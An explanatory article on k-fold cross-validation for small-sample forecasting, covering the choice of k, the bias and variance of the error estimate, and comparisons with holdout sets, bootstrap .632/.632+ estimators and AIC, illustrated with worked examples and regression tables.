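# K-fold cross-validation for forecasting models with few data: the choice of k, the bias of the error estimate and the problem of time order

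## What is k-fold cross-validation, and which error does it estimate?

K-fold cross-validation estimates how large a predictive model's errors will be on data not used to build it. The forecaster divides the data into k parts of about equal size, called folds, fits the model to all but one fold, and predicts the observations in the remaining fold. The forecaster repeats this for each fold, so that every observation has a prediction from a model fitted without it. The estimate is the average error of these predictions.

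The method is very widely used because, according to Lei (2025) in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, it requires only a way to fit the model and a way to score a prediction. Other methods often also require a probability formula for the data or a measure of the model's complexity.

### Loss, and why the fitting data give too low an error

A loss is a number that measures how bad a single prediction is. For quantities, the usual loss is squared error, the square of the difference between the outcome and the prediction. A forecast of 12 degrees for a day that reaches 15 has a loss of 9, and a miss twice as large has a loss four times as large. For categories, such as rain or no rain, the usual loss is 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The average 0-1 loss is the share of predictions that were wrong.

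The forecaster wants to know the model's average loss on new cases. The average loss on the data used to fit the model is too low an estimate, because fitting pulls the predictions towards the observations, including their noise. As Lei explains, the same noise then enters both the fit and the score. A model that only stored past cases and returned their outcomes would have zero error on those cases but might predict new ones badly. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, also notes that error on the fitting data cannot distinguish memorising from learning something general.

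The numbers 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 16 and 17 show the effect in a mild form. The simplest model predicts any new number by their mean, 10, and its average squared error on these ten numbers is 20.6. If the numbers came from a distribution with mean 9 and variance 20, which a forecaster could not know in practice, the best prediction of a new number would be 9. Yet predicting 9 gives a larger average squared error on the ten numbers, 21.6, because a sample's own mean always has the smallest average squared distance from that sample. On new numbers, the average squared error would be 20 (the variance) for a prediction of 9 and 21 for a prediction of 10.

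### The procedure

With n observations, the steps are these.

1. Choose k and shuffle the observations into random order.
2. Deal them into k folds of equal or nearly equal size, without replacement, so that each observation lands in exactly one fold.
3. Hold out one fold and fit the model to the others, which together contain m = n(k-1)/k observations.
4. Predict every observation in the held-out fold and record the losses.
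5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each remaining fold, starting every fit afresh. This takes k fits in all and leaves n losses, one for each observation.
6. Average the n losses. The result is the error estimate.
7. Fit the model once more, to all n observations, and use this last model for forecasting.

Write yᵢ for the outcome of observation i, ŷᵢ for its prediction from the model fitted without its fold, and L for the loss. Then

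error estimate = (1/n) × [L(y₁, ŷ₁) + L(y₂, ŷ₂) + … + L(yₙ, ŷₙ)]

Some authors, including Arlot and Celisse (2009) in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, average the losses within each fold and then average the k results. This gives the same estimate as averaging all the losses at once when the folds are equal in size, but otherwise it gives slightly more weight to observations in smaller folds.

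"Fit" in step 3 has to cover everything the forecaster does with the data. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) treat the complete procedure as what is being tested, including any rescaling of the variables and any selection of predictors. If the forecaster uses all n observations to select predictors and only then makes the folds, the held-out outcomes have already influenced the models meant to predict them.

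The last step produces a model that nobody has tested. Raschka defends the same step for a single split into fitting and test data, arguing that there is no reason to withhold the test data after the test and that a model fitted to more data will usually predict better. The k models from the folds serve only to estimate the error, so the forecaster can discard them.

Shuffling makes sense only if the order of the observations carries no information. The standard theory therefore assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes from the same distribution and knowing one does not help predict the others. Observations ordered in time often violate this assumption.

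### Ten numbers in five folds

With k = 5, shuffling and splitting the same ten numbers might give the pairs in the table below. For each held-out pair, the model predicts both numbers to be the mean of the eight numbers outside it.

| Fold | Held out | Mean of the other eight | Squared errors | Fold's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 9 | 11 | 64, 4 | 34 |
| 2 | 5, 11 | 10.5 | 30.25, 0.25 | 15.25 |
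| 3 | 6, 14 | 10 | 16, 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 7, 17 | 9.5 | 6.25, 56.25 | 31.25 |
| 5 | 12, 16 | 9 | 9, 49 | 29 |

The ten squared errors add up to 251, so the error estimate is 25.1, compared with 20.6 on the fitting data. The forecaster then refits the model to all ten numbers and predicts 10 for future values.

The estimate depends on how the data are shuffled. For these ten numbers, it ranges from 20.7 with the most favourable pairing to 31.8 with the least favourable. Repeated k-fold deals with this by averaging the estimates from several random divisions of the same data. Over all possible pairings, the average here is 25.75. As Baygin and colleagues point out, repetition cannot show how the result would vary across fresh data sets.

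Leave-one-out is the case k = n, in which each fold is a single observation and the shuffle makes no difference. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, derived the leave-one-out estimate for the sample mean under squared error. It equals n/(n-1) times s², where s² is the sum of squared deviations from the mean divided by n-1. For the ten numbers, s² is 22.9 and the leave-one-out estimate is 25.4.

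When a model predicts categories, many forecasters use stratified folds, each of which has roughly the same proportion of every category as the whole data set. Raschka shows why this helps with an example of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species. A random split put 38, 28 and 34 flowers of the three species in the training set and left 12, 22 and 16 for the test set.

### The bias and variance of an estimate

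The bias of an error estimate is the average difference, over data sets, between the estimate and the error it is meant to measure. Its variance is how much it scatters from one data set, or one division into folds, to the next. The error on the fitting data is biased. For samples of ten from the distribution above, it averages 18, while the sample mean has an average loss of 22 on new cases. The bias is therefore -4, and averaging the results of many such samples would not remove it.

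A positive bias in an error estimate makes the model look worse than it is, but a positive bias in the share of correct predictions makes it look better. Baygin and colleagues warn against confusing the bias and variance of the estimate with those of the model. A model whose predictions barely change from one sample to another can still have a very unreliable error estimate if it was tested on few cases.

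### Three errors the estimate might measure

The bias of a cross-validation estimate depends on which error it is meant to estimate, and there are three candidates. We can calculate all three for the ten numbers using the assumed distribution. Predicting a new number by some value c gives an average loss of 20 + (c - 9)², and predicting it by the mean of a random sample of size r gives an average loss of 20 + 20/r.

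| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the fitted model | Average loss on new cases of the one model fitted to these ten numbers | 21 |
| Expected error at size n | The same, averaged over all samples of ten | 22 |
| Expected error at size m | The same, averaged over all samples of eight | 22.5 |

Lei shows that, for independent and identically distributed observations, the k-fold estimate is unbiased for the expected error of a model fitted to m observations. Each held-out observation is new to a model fitted to m others, so the expected value of each of the n losses, and therefore of their mean, is the expected error at size m. The estimate can be biased for the expected error at size n because each fold's model is fitted to fewer than n observations.

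A single estimate can still miss all three values, as 25.1 does. Lei divides the difference into stages, each of which can be calculated in this example. The five fold models, which predict 11, 10.5, 10, 9.5 and 9, have true errors of 24, 22.25, 21, 20.25 and 20, an average of 21.5. The gap between 25.1 and 21.5 is by far the largest and comes from testing each model on only two numbers. These five models also happened to be somewhat better than typical models fitted to eight observations, whose expected error is 22.5. Going from eight observations to ten lowers the expected error to 22, and the particular ten numbers at hand gave a slightly better model than average, with an error of 21.

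A forecaster about to use a particular model presumably cares most about the error of that model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for linear regression fitted by least squares, the estimate is a poor guide to that error. The ten numbers illustrate why, since their mean is the least-squares fit when there are no predictors. If 3 is added to each number, the held-out numbers and the predictions all rise by 3, so the differences between them don't change and the error estimate is still 25.1. But the fitted mean is now 13, and if the source still has mean 9, the error of the fitted model rises from 21 to 36. The estimate depends only on how the numbers are spread around their own mean, whereas the error of the fitted model depends on how far that mean is from the source's mean. When the data follow a normal distribution, the spread and the mean of a sample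 are independent, so the estimate contains no information about whether this sample's mean happens to be close to the true one.

Bates and colleagues state that cross-validation on one data set estimates the error of the model fitted to it no better than cross-validation on a second data set with the same predictor values but separately drawn outcomes. Consistent with this, in a simulation with 100 observations and 20 predictors, the estimate had a smaller mean squared difference from the average error over samples than from the error of the fitted model.

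The proof assumes that the true relation is linear and that the errors are normal with constant variance. If the number of predictors is fixed and the number of observations, n, grows, the differences between the three targets shrink faster than the spread of the estimate, so the distinction stops mattering. It still matters when the number of predictors is a sizeable fraction of n, as it often is for forecasters with short records.

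Lei gives a more reassuring result for leave-one-out. If dropping one observation typically changes the loss on a new case by at most ε, and B bounds the size of the losses, then the mean squared gap between the estimate and the error of the fitted model is at most B²/n + 6Bε. This bound is useful when the sample is large and the fitting method is stable. For 30 observations and 0-1 loss, where B is 1, the first term alone allows a typical gap of 18 percentage points. With few data, it therefore seems safer to read the estimate as the average performance of the fitting method at roughly this sample size than as the error of the fitted model.

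### Estimating an error and choosing a model

Cross-validation is also used to choose between models, and for that purpose only the order of their estimated errors matters. Suppose the forecaster wonders whether the median would predict better than the mean. With the same five folds, predicting each pair by the median of the other eight numbers gives an estimated error of 27.9, against 25.1 for the mean, so the forecaster picks the mean. Raschka gives the example of three models with accuracies of 75, 70 and 65 per cent. If the estimate for each model is ten points too low, the models are still ranked correctly, even though the estimate for the best one is quite wrong.

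However, the bias is not guaranteed to be equal for every model. Arlot and Celisse say that choosing well depends on getting the sign of the difference in error right between models close to the best one, and that the procedure that estimates errors most accurately does not necessarily choose best. The chosen model's estimated error also tends to be too low, because that estimate was used to select the model.

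Cross-validation was first used to estimate error. Stone traces the idea to Larson, who in 1931 randomly divided the sample in an educational study to see how much less accurate a regression was on data not used to fit it. Ten years later Horst found a similar drop when predicting success in marriage. Both used a single split into two parts. Leaving out one case at a time developed in the 1960s in work on discrimination, the problem of deciding which of several groups a case belongs to. Efron (1983) cites a 1968 paper by Lachenbruch and Mickey as a good reference. Also in 1968, Mosteller and Tukey described the method in general terms and remarked that repeating it for every case "squeezes the data almost dry."

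Stone presented his paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1973. UCL Department of Statistical Science's *A little more than half a century ago* (2024) credits it with the first definition of leave-one-out, but Stone himself credited Mosteller and Tukey with the first clear general statement. His own "small step" was to use the same criterion both to choose a predictor and to assess it. He thought the word "validation" had "a ring of excessive confidence about it" and preferred "assessment".

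According to Arlot and Celisse, Allen and Geisser developed leave-one-out independently at about the same time. Allen's version was called PRESS, which Golub, Heath and Wahba treat as another name for ordinary cross-validation. Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, described a more general scheme that omits any chosen number of observations at a time. Arlot and Celisse also credit Geisser with introducing k-fold cross-validation as an alternative to leave-one-out, whose n separate fits required a lot of computation.

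## Why divide scarce data into folds instead of holding some out or resampling with replacement?

K-fold cross-validation is one of several ways to use the same observations for both fitting and testing. A forecaster could instead hold out a single test set, average the results of many random splits, or use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement. These methods usually give similar answers with thousands of observations, but with a few dozen, the choice affects how much data each model is fitted to, how many observations are used for testing, and how much the result depends on chance.

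### The cost of a single held-out set

Suppose a forecaster with 40 observations sets aside 10 at random, fits the model to the other 30 and averages the 10 test losses. This takes only one fit, and the average is an unbiased estimate of the error of that particular model. K-fold cross-validation does not give an unbiased estimate of one particular model's error, because its losses come from k different models. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* similarly describes a split sample as a test of one specific model, and resampling by bootstrap as a test of the whole model-building process.

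The average of only 10 held-out losses is an imprecise estimate of the expected loss. If the forecast errors are normal with mean zero and variance σ², each squared error has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so the mean of t independent squared errors has a standard error of σ²√(2/t). This is 0.45σ² for 10 test cases and 0.22σ² for all 40. For a temperature forecast with a true mean squared error of 9, the estimate would have a standard error of about 4 from the held-out set, but about 2 if every observation could serve as a test. K-fold cross-validation tests all 40, although its losses are not quite independent, because the fold models share training data and each observation helps to fit the models that predict the other folds.

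Enlarging the test set to 20 cases reduces the standard error to 0.32σ², but it leaves only 20 of the 40 observations for fitting. For a least-squares regression with eight normally distributed predictors and noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on new cases is 1.30σ² when the model is fitted to 40 observations, 1.45σ² with 30 and 1.89σ² with 20. *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) treats the size of the test set as a decision problem and finds that the best size depends on the model, the data and the analyst's tolerance for an uncertain evaluation.

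With the ten numbers from the previous section, the error estimate from a single holdout can depend heavily on which pair is held out. A forecaster who held out 9 and 11 would predict 10 for both and report a mean squared error of 1. Holding out 16 and 17 would give 66.3. Five-fold cross-validation on the same numbers always gives an estimate between 20.7 and 31.8, however they are divided into folds.

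Rare events make the problem worse. Baygin and colleagues describe a random test set of 18 cases, of which about three should be positive. An unlucky draw might contain only one. A model that missed it could still classify the other 17 correctly, for an accuracy of 94.4 per cent, but one positive case is too few to show much about how well the model detects positives. They recommend reporting the number of test cases as well as the percentage held out.

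Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014), in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, compared holding data out with five alternatives on real records. They divided a Scottish registry of births into 150 data sets of about 128 women each and fitted a model to each set to predict emergency caesarean delivery. They then used the rest of the registry to measure how well each model really performed. They measured performance with the C statistic, the share of all pairs of one case and one non-case in which the model gives the case the higher probability. Holding out a third of each data set gave significantly larger errors in the estimated C statistic than any of the alternatives, which included 10-fold cross-validation, leave-one-out and the bootstrap.

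*On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) also favours cross-validation, which estimated performance on medical images more accurately than held-out sets in all 24 comparisons and had its largest advantage in small samples. Training took about five times as much computing with five-fold cross-validation. For a regression on 40 observations the extra computing is trivial, so a forecaster with few data has little reason to accept the imprecision of a single random split.

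### Why equal use of the observations matters

One remedy is to repeat the random split and average the results, which is called Monte Carlo cross-validation. Unlike k-fold, it lets the forecaster choose the size of the test set and the number of fits separately. *Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (Afendras and Markatou, 2015) shows that the variance of the average has two parts. One shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of splits. The other is the covariance between the results of two splits, which more repetition does not remove because every split reuses the same data.

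They also find that, for the sample mean and for regression under squared error, fitting to half the data minimises the variance. But that result is only about variance. In the regression above, a model fitted to 20 of the 40 observations has a noticeably larger expected error than one fitted to all 40.

Independent random splits use the observations unevenly. With five splits that each hold out a fifth of the data, any one observation has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of never being tested and a 26 per cent chance of being tested more than once. K-fold cross-validation divides the observations into folds without replacement, so each observation is tested exactly once and helps to fit exactly k-1 models. When k is 5, this takes the same number of fits as the five random splits. However, because the folds are drawn without replacement, a fold with high values leaves lower values for training,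 which can increase the measured error of some forecasts.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, worked out how much variance the uneven use adds when observations are independent and identically distributed. An observation affects the error estimate in two ways, through its own loss when it is held out and through the models it helps to fit. Three quantities describe these effects:

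- A is the variance, across observations, of the loss an observation contributes as a test case, averaged over possible training sets.
- B is the variance of its influence as a training case on the expected error of the fitted model, scaled by the size of the training set.
- C is the covariance between the two effects.

When every observation has equal weight in both roles, as in k-fold, the leading term of the variance is (A + B + 2C)/n. For S random splits with m observations in each training set, uneven use adds

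extra variance = (1/(nS)) × [A × m/(n-m) + B × (n-m)/m - 2C]

The extra term is never negative. It falls as the number of splits grows and is zero for k-fold, whether or not the forecaster repeats the procedure.

The formula simplifies in large samples because B and C vanish if the forecaster scores the model with the same smooth loss that the fit minimises, such as squared error for a least-squares regression. One more training observation then moves the coefficients slightly but hardly changes the expected loss, which is flat around its minimum. For five random 80/20 splits, m/(n-m) is 4, so the extra variance is 4A/(5n), or 0.8A/n. The total is 1.8A/n, compared with A/n for 5-fold, so random splitting gives a standard error 34 per cent larger for the same number of fits.

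A single held-out set is the case S = 1 in the formula. With 30 training and 10 test observations, m/(n-m) is 3, so the variance is four times that of k-fold, which agrees with the standard errors of 0.45σ² and 0.22σ² above. With 100 random 80/20 splits, the variance is only 1.04 times that of k-fold. Uneven use therefore matters most to a forecaster who can run only a few fits. One who can run 100 could instead repeat 5-fold cross-validation 20 times and avoid the extra variance.

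These ratios come from a large-sample approximation. In O'Connell and Speiser's simulations with 250 to 1,000 observations, the leading terms alone could miss the total variance by up to 23 per cent, while adding the joint effects of pairs of observations brought the prediction within about 6 per cent. With 40 observations, 1.8 is a rough guide. B and C can also matter substantially when the forecaster fits with one loss and scores with another. In the same simulations, they made up 45 per cent of the variance from the leading terms for a smoothing method that predicted probabilities.

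The comparison is exact for the ten numbers. The mean of five independently drawn pairs has a standard deviation of 6.8, compared with 2.6 for the 5-fold estimate. Because the data are fixed, all of this scatter comes from how the forecaster divides them.

### Resampling with replacement

A bootstrap sample is drawn with replacement and has the same size as the original data, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. The chance that n draws all miss a given observation is (1 - 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 0.368 as n grows. For large n, each bootstrap sample therefore contains, on average, about 63.2 per cent of the distinct observations. For 40 observations the average is 63.7 per cent, or between 25 and 26 of them.

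The forecaster should not test each model on all the original data, because most of those observations also helped to fit it. The usual solution is the leave-one-out bootstrap, which averages each observation's loss over the models whose bootstrap samples omitted it, and then averages over all observations. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, describe this as a smoothed version of leave-one-out cross-validation, since each observation is predicted by many slightly different models instead of one.

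The smoothing lowers the variance, but the estimate is usually too high because the models are fitted to fewer distinct observations. Repeated draws of the same observation raise the estimate further by giving that observation extra weight. Efron and Tibshirani found that the estimate is close to the error from fitting to half the sample. For the mean of ten numbers, the two match exactly. Under the distribution assumed in the previous section, the leave-one-out bootstrap averages 24, which is the expected error of a mean of five numbers.

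Efron proposed a correction in 1983, the .632 estimator. It takes a weighted average of the error on the fitting data, which is usually too low, and the leave-one-out bootstrap, which is usually too high:

.632 estimate = 0.368 × fitting error + 0.632 × bootstrap error

The weights come from a rough argument about distance. Fitting error is measured at zero distance from the training data. A case missing from a bootstrap sample typically lies about 1/0.632 times as far from that sample as a new case lies from the full training data, because the sample has fewer distinct points near it. If error rises linearly with distance, the error for a new case lies 63.2 per cent of the way from the fitting error to the bootstrap error.

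The .632 bootstrap estimate of error can be too low for models that fit their training data perfectly. Efron and Tibshirani give the example of a nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns each case the category of the most similar past case. If the categories are coin flips, the rule's true error rate is 50 per cent. Its fitting error is zero, because every training case is its own nearest neighbour, so the .632 estimate is 0.368 × 0 + 0.632 × 50, or 31.6 per cent.

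They therefore introduced the .632+ estimator, which gives the bootstrap error more weight when overfitting is severe:

R = (bootstrap error - fitting error) / (no-information error - fitting error)

w = 0.632 / (1 - 0.368R)

.632+ estimate = (1 - w) × fitting error + w × bootstrap error

The no-information error is the loss the model would have if predictors and outcomes were unrelated. The forecaster estimates it by comparing every prediction with every outcome. R measures overfitting on a scale from 0 to 1, and the full method limits it to that range if it falls outside by chance. When R = 0, the weight w is 0.632 and the formula reduces to the .632 estimate. When R = 1, the weight is 1, so the estimate in the coin-flip example is the correct 50 per cent.

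The table compares the methods on the ten numbers. The last column gives each method's average over many samples of ten from the assumed distribution, where the expected error at size n is 22.

| Method | Average result for these ten numbers | Standard deviation from the random division | Average over many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out pair | 25.75 | 15.2 | 22.5 |
| Five random pairs | 25.75 | 6.8 | 22.5 |
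| Five folds | 25.75 | 2.6 | 22.5 |
| Leave-one-out bootstrap, unlimited resamples | 27.5 | 0 | 24 |
| .632 estimator, unlimited resamples | 24.9 | 0 | 21.8 |

### When the bootstrap does better than k-fold

Efron and Tibshirani ran 24 experiments with between 14 and 100 training observations. In the median experiment, the .632+ estimate had a root mean squared error 78 per cent as large as that of leave-one-out cross-validation. However, all 24 experiments predicted categories and used 0-1 loss, so changing a single training case could flip a prediction from right to wrong. Averaging over bootstrap samples smooths out these jumps. Squared error on numerical outcomes has no such jumps, and Efron and Tibshirani expected little difference there between the leave-one-out bootstrap and leave-one-out cross-validation. The 78 per cent figure may therefore not carry over to forecasts of quantities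 such as temperature or income.

Some of the bootstrap's advantage also disappears when cross-validation uses the same amount of computing. In one experiment with 20 observations and a nearest-neighbour rule, a single run of 5-fold cross-validation had a root mean squared error of 13.4 percentage points. Averaging ten runs, which requires 50 fits, reduced it to 11.0. The .632+ bootstrap estimate, also from 50 fits, had an error of 9.9. The older .632 estimate did worst, at 16.2, because the nearest-neighbour rule made no errors on the data it was fitted to.

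Martin and Hirschberg (1995), in *Small Sample Statistics for Classification Error Rates I*, preferred 10-fold cross-validation to the .632 estimator, whose bias could favour the wrong model in a comparison. They simulated samples of 10 to 100 observations for several kinds of classifier. The .632 estimator's variance averaged 80 per cent of that of 10-fold cross-validation, but the size and even the direction of its bias changed with the model. For decision trees, which classify cases through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, the estimate was too high when the true error rate was below about 10 per cent and too low above that. Their study came before the .632+ correction, which addresses part of this problem.

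The correction has a problem of its own when there are many candidate predictors and few observations. In *A comparison of bootstrap methods and an adjusted bootstrap approach*, Jiang and Simon simulated 20 patients, each with measurements on 800 genes. Within each training set, they selected ten genes afresh and fitted a simple linear rule to separate two groups of patients. The table shows the average estimated error rate in per cent, with the standard deviation over 1,000 simulations in brackets.

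| Method | No gene informative | 16 genes informative |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 50.0 | 18.4 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 52.7 (20.6) | 20.6 (15.2) |
| .632 estimator | 34.4 (3.9) | 22.9 (6.4) |
| .632+ estimator | 51.6 (5.4) | 31.8 (11.1) |

With no informative genes, the .632 estimate makes a useless rule look moderately successful, while .632+ is accurate and stable. With 16 informative genes, .632 has the smallest mean squared error of the three and .632+ is far too high. A rule chosen from 800 genes fits 20 patients almost perfectly whether or not the genes carry real information. The .632+ formula counts this as severe overfitting and gives most of the weight to the bootstrap error, which is too high because each model was trained on only about 13 distinct patients. Leave-one-out is close to the truth on average in both cases, but a single estimate could be off by 15 or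 20 points. Since a forecaster doesn't know in advance whether the predictors are informative, neither bootstrap estimator is a safe default here.

Medical researchers often use a different bootstrap correction. They fit a model to each bootstrap sample and score it on both that sample and the original data. The average difference between the two scores estimates the optimism of the fitting process, and they subtract it from the score of the model fitted to all the data. Smith and colleagues found that this method and 10-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times had similar errors in their clinical data. In simulations with five or fewer events per predictor, the bootstrap tended to overstate performance, but with two events per predictor it generally had the lower mean squared error.

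Their results also show the value of repeating k-fold. On one of the caesarean data sets, 50 separate runs of 10-fold cross-validation gave C statistics from 0.594 to 0.773, where 0.5 means no better than chance. When each result was an average of 20 runs, the range narrowed to 0.669 to 0.707. The range for the bootstrap was 0.686 to 0.700. The C statistic is especially sensitive to the folds because, as O'Connell and Speiser point out, ordinary k-fold compares only cases and non-cases in the same fold. Squared error doesn't have this problem because one run scores every observation.

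For numerical forecasts judged by squared error, repeated k-fold therefore seems the better default. It uses every observation equally, and when k is 3 or more, each model is trained on more distinct observations than a bootstrap model. Its bias also does not depend on how closely the model can fit the training data. The .632+ estimator is most attractive for predicting categories from a few predictors, where its lower variance can outweigh a modest bias.

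### When there are too few data to split

Sometimes even k-fold leaves too few observations to fit the model. A forecaster can then use a criterion that fits the model once, to all the data, and adds a penalty for the number of fitted parameters, d. The best known is Akaike's information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = -2 × log-likelihood + 2d

The likelihood is the probability, or probability density, that the fitted model gives to the observed data. For a model with normal errors, AIC equals n times the logarithm of the average squared fitting error, plus 2d and a constant that is the same for all models of the same data. AIC ranks models, with lower values being better, but it does not give the size of the error in units such as degrees or dollars.

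Mallows' Cp applies the same idea to squared error. One version, in the units of the loss, adds 2dσ²/n to the average squared fitting error, where σ² is the noise variance. For the ten numbers, the model's only parameter is the mean, so d = 1. With the estimated variance of 22.9, the result is 20.6 + 2 × 22.9/10, or 25.2, close to the 5-fold estimate of 25.1. With the true variance of 20, the penalty is 4, exactly the average amount by which the fitting error is too low.

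These criteria require assumptions that cross-validation does not. AIC requires a likelihood, and its penalty is justified when the model is at least approximately correct and n is large relative to d. The parameter count must also reflect how the forecaster chose the model. If someone searches 50 possible predictors and keeps the best three, counting only three coefficients makes the penalty much too small. Cross-validation can account for that search by repeating it within every training set. However, the likelihood of a time-series model can include serial correlation, so the forecaster can use AIC without splitting the series.

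Cp is also limited because it estimates error at the predictor values already in the data, which Efron and Tibshirani distinguish from error on entirely new cases. In the regression with eight predictors, these two errors are 1.23σ² and 1.30σ² with 40 observations, but 1.45σ² and 1.89σ² with 20. With few data, Cp could therefore be much too optimistic for a forecaster whose predictors will take new values next year.

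AIC tends to select too many parameters in small samples. A common correction, AICc, adds 2d(d+1)/(n-d-1) for a model with d parameters and n observations. With 12 annual observations and eight parameters, the ordinary penalty is 16 and the correction adds 48. A correction this large is a sign that 12 observations cannot support the model, however the forecaster evaluates it.

The choice of criterion also depends on the goal. Arlot and Celisse explain that AIC and Cp are designed to select a model with low prediction error, whereas the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is designed to identify the true model when it is among the candidates. They cite a proof by Yang that, in regression, no selection procedure can be fully optimal for both goals. Forecasters usually want low prediction error, which favours AIC over BIC. Stone showed in 1977 that AIC and leave-one-out cross-validation scored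 by log-likelihood lead to the same choice in large samples if the model is correct. AICc is a reasonable way to rank candidates for a short record and a simple model with a credible likelihood, but a forecaster who needs to state the size of future errors still has to estimate it separately.

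## How biased is the estimate, and how does k change the bias?

K-fold cross-validation usually slightly overestimates a model's error, because each fold's model is fitted to only m = n(k-1)/k of the n observations and most models improve with more data. The bias shrinks as k rises, because m moves closer to n.

### The learning curve between m and n

The learning curve gives a model's expected error for each number of observations it might be fitted to. On average, the k-fold estimate equals the height of this curve at m, while the forecaster wants its height at n. Therefore

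bias = expected error at size m - expected error at size n

Arlot points out in *Validation croisée* (2017) that the bias does not depend on the number of splits. For example, repeating 5-fold cross-validation 20 times reduces the scatter of the estimate but does not change its bias.

Learning curves usually fall steeply at first and then flatten, so the bias is largest in small samples. Five-fold cross-validation trains each model on 24 of the 30 observations in a short record, or 2,400 of the 3,000 in a long one. Training on all 30 instead can improve the model noticeably, but training on all 3,000 will hardly change it.

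*Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* (2020) supports this explanation with artificial data, for which the true performance on unseen cases could be measured. The cross-validated C statistics were considerably lower than the true performance of models trained on the full sample. They were much closer to that of models trained on 90 per cent of the sample, so the smaller training sets caused most of the bias.

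A forecast with no fitted parameters, such as "next year will be like this year", has a flat learning curve and therefore no bias of this kind. A few methods can get worse with more data, and the bias can then be negative. Arlot gives the example of the nearest-neighbour rule, whose expected error rises with sample size for some distributions.

### The sample mean

The bias is easy to derive when the model predicts every new value by the mean of m past values. If the observations are independent with variance σ², a new value has variance σ² around the true mean and the sample mean has variance σ²/m around it. The two deviations are independent, so their variances add up:

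expected error at size m = σ²(1 + 1/m)

The bias is σ²(1/m - 1/n). Since 1/m equals k/((k-1)n), this simplifies to σ²/((k-1)n). For samples of ten from the earlier distribution with variance 20, the expected error at size n is 22. The bias is 2 with two folds, 0.5 with five and 0.22 with leave-one-out.

Arlot extends this to any model whose expected error has the form a + b/n, where a is the error that would remain with unlimited data and b/n is the extra error from estimating the model from n observations. Cross-validation estimates a correctly on average but multiplies b/n by n/m, where m is the size of each training set. This factor equals k/(k-1), so two folds double b/n, five folds add 25 per cent and ten folds add 11 per cent. For the sample mean, b/n is a small part of the error, so even doubling it adds little bias. It is much larger for a model with many parameters and few data.

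### A regression on 30 observations

Consider a least-squares regression with an intercept and p normally distributed predictors, where the true relation is linear and the noise has variance σ². Its expected squared error on new cases is

expected error at size m = σ²(1 + 1/m)(1 + p/(m-p-2)) = σ²(m+1)(m-2)/(m(m-p-2))

The factor 1 + 1/m is the same as for the sample mean, and the other factor comes from estimating the p slopes. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) derives the version without an intercept, σ²(1 + p/(m-p-1)). Estimating an intercept uses one more observation, which changes m-p-1 to m-p-2, and introduces the factor 1 + 1/m.

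The table applies the formula to 30 observations, with errors in units of σ².

| Number of folds | m | Expected error, 5 predictors | Bias | Expected error, 12 predictors | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 1.733 | 38% | 13.867 | 667% |
| 5 | 24 | 1.348 | 7% | 2.292 | 27% |
| 10 | 27 | 1.296 | 3% | 1.994 | 10% |
| 30 (leave-one-out) | 29 | 1.270 | 1% | 1.862 | 3% |
| Final model | 30 | 1.258 | | 1.808 | |

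With 30 observations and five predictors, the bias is serious only when k = 2. With 12 predictors, 2-fold cross-validation fits each model to 15 observations, which is barely enough to estimate the coefficients, so the error estimate is useless. Even 5-fold cross-validation then overstates the error by about a quarter. With 120 observations and five predictors, the 5-fold bias is only 1.4 per cent.

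Bates and colleagues explain that if the number of predictors grows in proportion to n, the bias for a fixed k approaches a constant rather than zero. With one predictor for every six observations, the formula gives a limit of 5.3 per cent for five folds. They also warn that methods which select a few predictors from many can behave quite differently when trained on m observations than on n, so the bias may be appreciable for these methods.

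For least squares, a forecaster can compute the leave-one-out estimate, with its small bias, from a single fit. The held-out error of observation i is exactly eᵢ/(1-hᵢ), where eᵢ is its ordinary residual and hᵢ is its leverage, which measures how strongly the observation affects its own fitted value. For the mean of ten numbers, every leverage is 1/10, so dividing each residual by 0.9 raises the average squared fitting error from 20.6 to 25.4, the leave-one-out estimate from earlier.

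The table is also too optimistic when leverage is uneven. In *Designing for Prediction*, Tipton (2026) calculated how much estimation error adds to the leave-one-out error under different arrangements of the predictors. With 100 observations and 10 predictors, skewed predictors made this added error about a third larger than it would be with equal leverage. Predictors that were both skewed and correlated with one another made it about 80 per cent larger. Since k-fold inflates the added error, skew probably increases the bias as well. Transforming the predictors, for example by taking the logarithm of rainfall, often helps. If a category has only one member, leave-one-out fails because removing that member leaves no data for estimating the category's effect.

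### Burman's expansion and correction

Burman (1989), in *A comparative study of ordinary cross-validation*, derived a general large-sample approximation:

bias ≈ c/((k-1)n)

The constant c depends on the model and the data, and grows with the number of fitted parameters. For a correct linear model with an intercept and p predictors, it is (p+1)σ². The approximation shows how the bias changes with k, but it can underestimate the bias when data are few. In the example with 30 observations and five predictors, it gives a bias of 0.050σ² for five folds, while the exact bias is 0.090σ². At 120 observations the two are much closer, at 0.0125σ² and 0.0142σ².

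Burman also proposed a correction, which needs no fits beyond those that the forecaster makes anyway:

1. Calculate the ordinary k-fold estimate.
2. Score each fold's model on all n observations, including those used to fit it, and average the k results.
3. Score the final model, fitted to all the data, on the same n observations.
4. Add the result of step 3 to the k-fold estimate and subtract the result of step 2.

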